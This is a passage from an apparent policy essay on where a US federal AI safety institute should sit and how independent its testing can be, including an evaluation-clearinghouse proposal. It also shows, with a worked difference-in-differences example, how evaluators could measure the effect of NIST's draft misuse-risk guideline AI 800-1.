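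In October, The Information reported a plan for the three senior officials moving to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI, which gave the institute another senior official to satisfy. Two former officials told the AP that staff reported informally to a White House office. The administration has not announced a formal transfer, and NIST released the uplift draft after these reports, so the institute is apparently still part of NIST.

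Supporters of the change told the AP that it could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point. If a test finds a week before release that a model is dangerous, someone who can call the developer's chief executive needs to know, and a memo sent up through NIST and the Commerce Department may arrive too late. Critics worry that officials will alter or play down findings to please the industry. The two sides are partly discussing different jobs. Being close to the president helps with urgent private warnings, but the public has more reason to trust a test when the testers' superiors have no stake in the result. The institute could do both jobs if it published its methods and results after developers had fixed the most dangerous problems.

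### An evaluation clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes leaving most of the testing to private auditors. A new federal clearinghouse would oversee them and accredit those that met minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to companies, which is the most valuable part of the proposal. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and assigning auditors mostly removes that reason.

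The Federation bases part of its argument on two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. The Federation expects such rulings to make neutral technical oversight by government agencies much harder. If it is right, moving the institute from NIST to a new independent agency would protect the institute less than its supporters might hope.

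The same problem applies to the clearinghouse, because a president who could influence NIST could also influence the people who accredit auditors. Spreading the tests among private firms would make it harder to suppress a result, but not impossible. The fees would also be voluntary, and the companies that most need an audit may be the least likely to opt in. The clearinghouse would also need standards for judging the auditors' work. NIST already writes documents of this kind, so the proposal would add to NIST's work more than replace it.

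### Whether the guidance achieved anything

Lane's method addresses what a standard achieves once it exists, while the argument so far has been about why the institute wrote what it did. She starts with a theory of change, a written account of how an activity should lead to a result. It has five stages. The *inputs* are resources such as experts' time and earlier research. The *activities* turn them into *outputs*, usually published documents. *Outcomes* are what people then do differently, and Lane treats adoption of the standard as the main one. The *goals* are the final benefits, such as faster innovation or trustworthy AI systems.

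Evaluators then compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the standard. Nobody can observe this directly, so they need a comparison group. Suppose that someone grades companies' safety policies out of 100. The policies of companies that followed a guideline improve from 30 to 45, and those of other companies improve from 15 to 24. The followers finish 21 points ahead, but they were already 15 points ahead at the start. Their own improvement of 15 points is also misleading, because the other companies improved too. One of the methods that Lane recommends, called difference in differences, subtracts one improvement from the other:

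$$(45 - 30) - (24 - 15) = 6 \text{ points}$$

This is the guideline's effect only if both groups would otherwise have improved equally. That is doubtful for a voluntary guideline, because the companies that choose to follow it may already be more careful and improve faster anyway. Lane warns about this kind of self-selection, and also that a measure may not capture what evaluators care about. For example, a policy can get a higher grade because the company hired a better writer.

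Economists have used such methods widely to study social programmes, but Lane notes that nobody had applied her approach to any standards, including those for AI. She designed it for documents that standards bodies approve by consensus. AI 800-1 is an agency's unfinished guideline, so the method needs some adapting, and the goal becomes reducing harm from misuse.

| Stage | In the case of AI 800-1 | Data |
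|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Staff time, earlier research, comments from more than 70 experts | Many of the comments are public, but the cost is not |
| Activities | Two rounds of drafting and comment | The dates are public, but the reasons for stopping are not |
| Outputs | Two drafts and no final version | Complete |
| Adoption | Use by companies, agencies and states | A few examples, but no survey or count |
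| Other outcomes | Better tests, stronger safeguards, more careful releases | Grades for companies' policies, with nothing to connect them to the draft |
| Goal | Less harm from misuse | Nothing that could show the draft's effect |

NIST's publication of two drafts is well documented, but their value depends on whether anybody acted on them, and the evidence for that is weaker. The known examples of use are NIST's own plan for security overlays and the CSIS guide to evaluation. Neither shows that a developer changed a test or delayed a release.

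Better evidence on adoption would be fairly easy to get. Lane suggests counting downloads and citations, surveying possible users, and checking whether published documents match a standard's advice. NIST has counted downloads of its catalogue of security controls, so it could presumably do the same for AI 800-1. Someone could also score companies' safety policies from before July 2024 and after January 2025 against the draft's 20 practices. Distinctive wording from the draft would be better evidence than similar ideas, because some developers had those ideas before the draft came out.

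A comparison group is harder to find, because every large developer could read the draft, and a company that never mentioned it may still have used it. Companies were also already writing their own safety policies and learning from one another's, so AI 800-1 should be compared with the policies they would have written anyway, not with a world without any guidance. Lane allows for this by letting evaluators compare a standard with an alternative one.

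Harm from misuse is harder still to study, because so little of it is discovered. If reported misuse fell, the cause could be better safeguards, better policing or a change in what criminals wanted.

A full evaluation could also cost more than the guideline. For comparison, Lane mentions a proposal in a different field to spend $5 million a year evaluating a national programme of AI research resources, which had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Spending $5 million would take half of the institute's budget. A survey of developers and a comparison of published policies would cost far less and would be a sensible place to start.

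Lane recommends collecting data before a standard comes out, so that evaluators know what its users did beforehand. For AI 800-1, it is too late to get accurate answers by interviewing companies about their practices in early 2024. The House bill would help with later guidelines by requiring the director to assess whether developers were adopting them and what hindered adoption.
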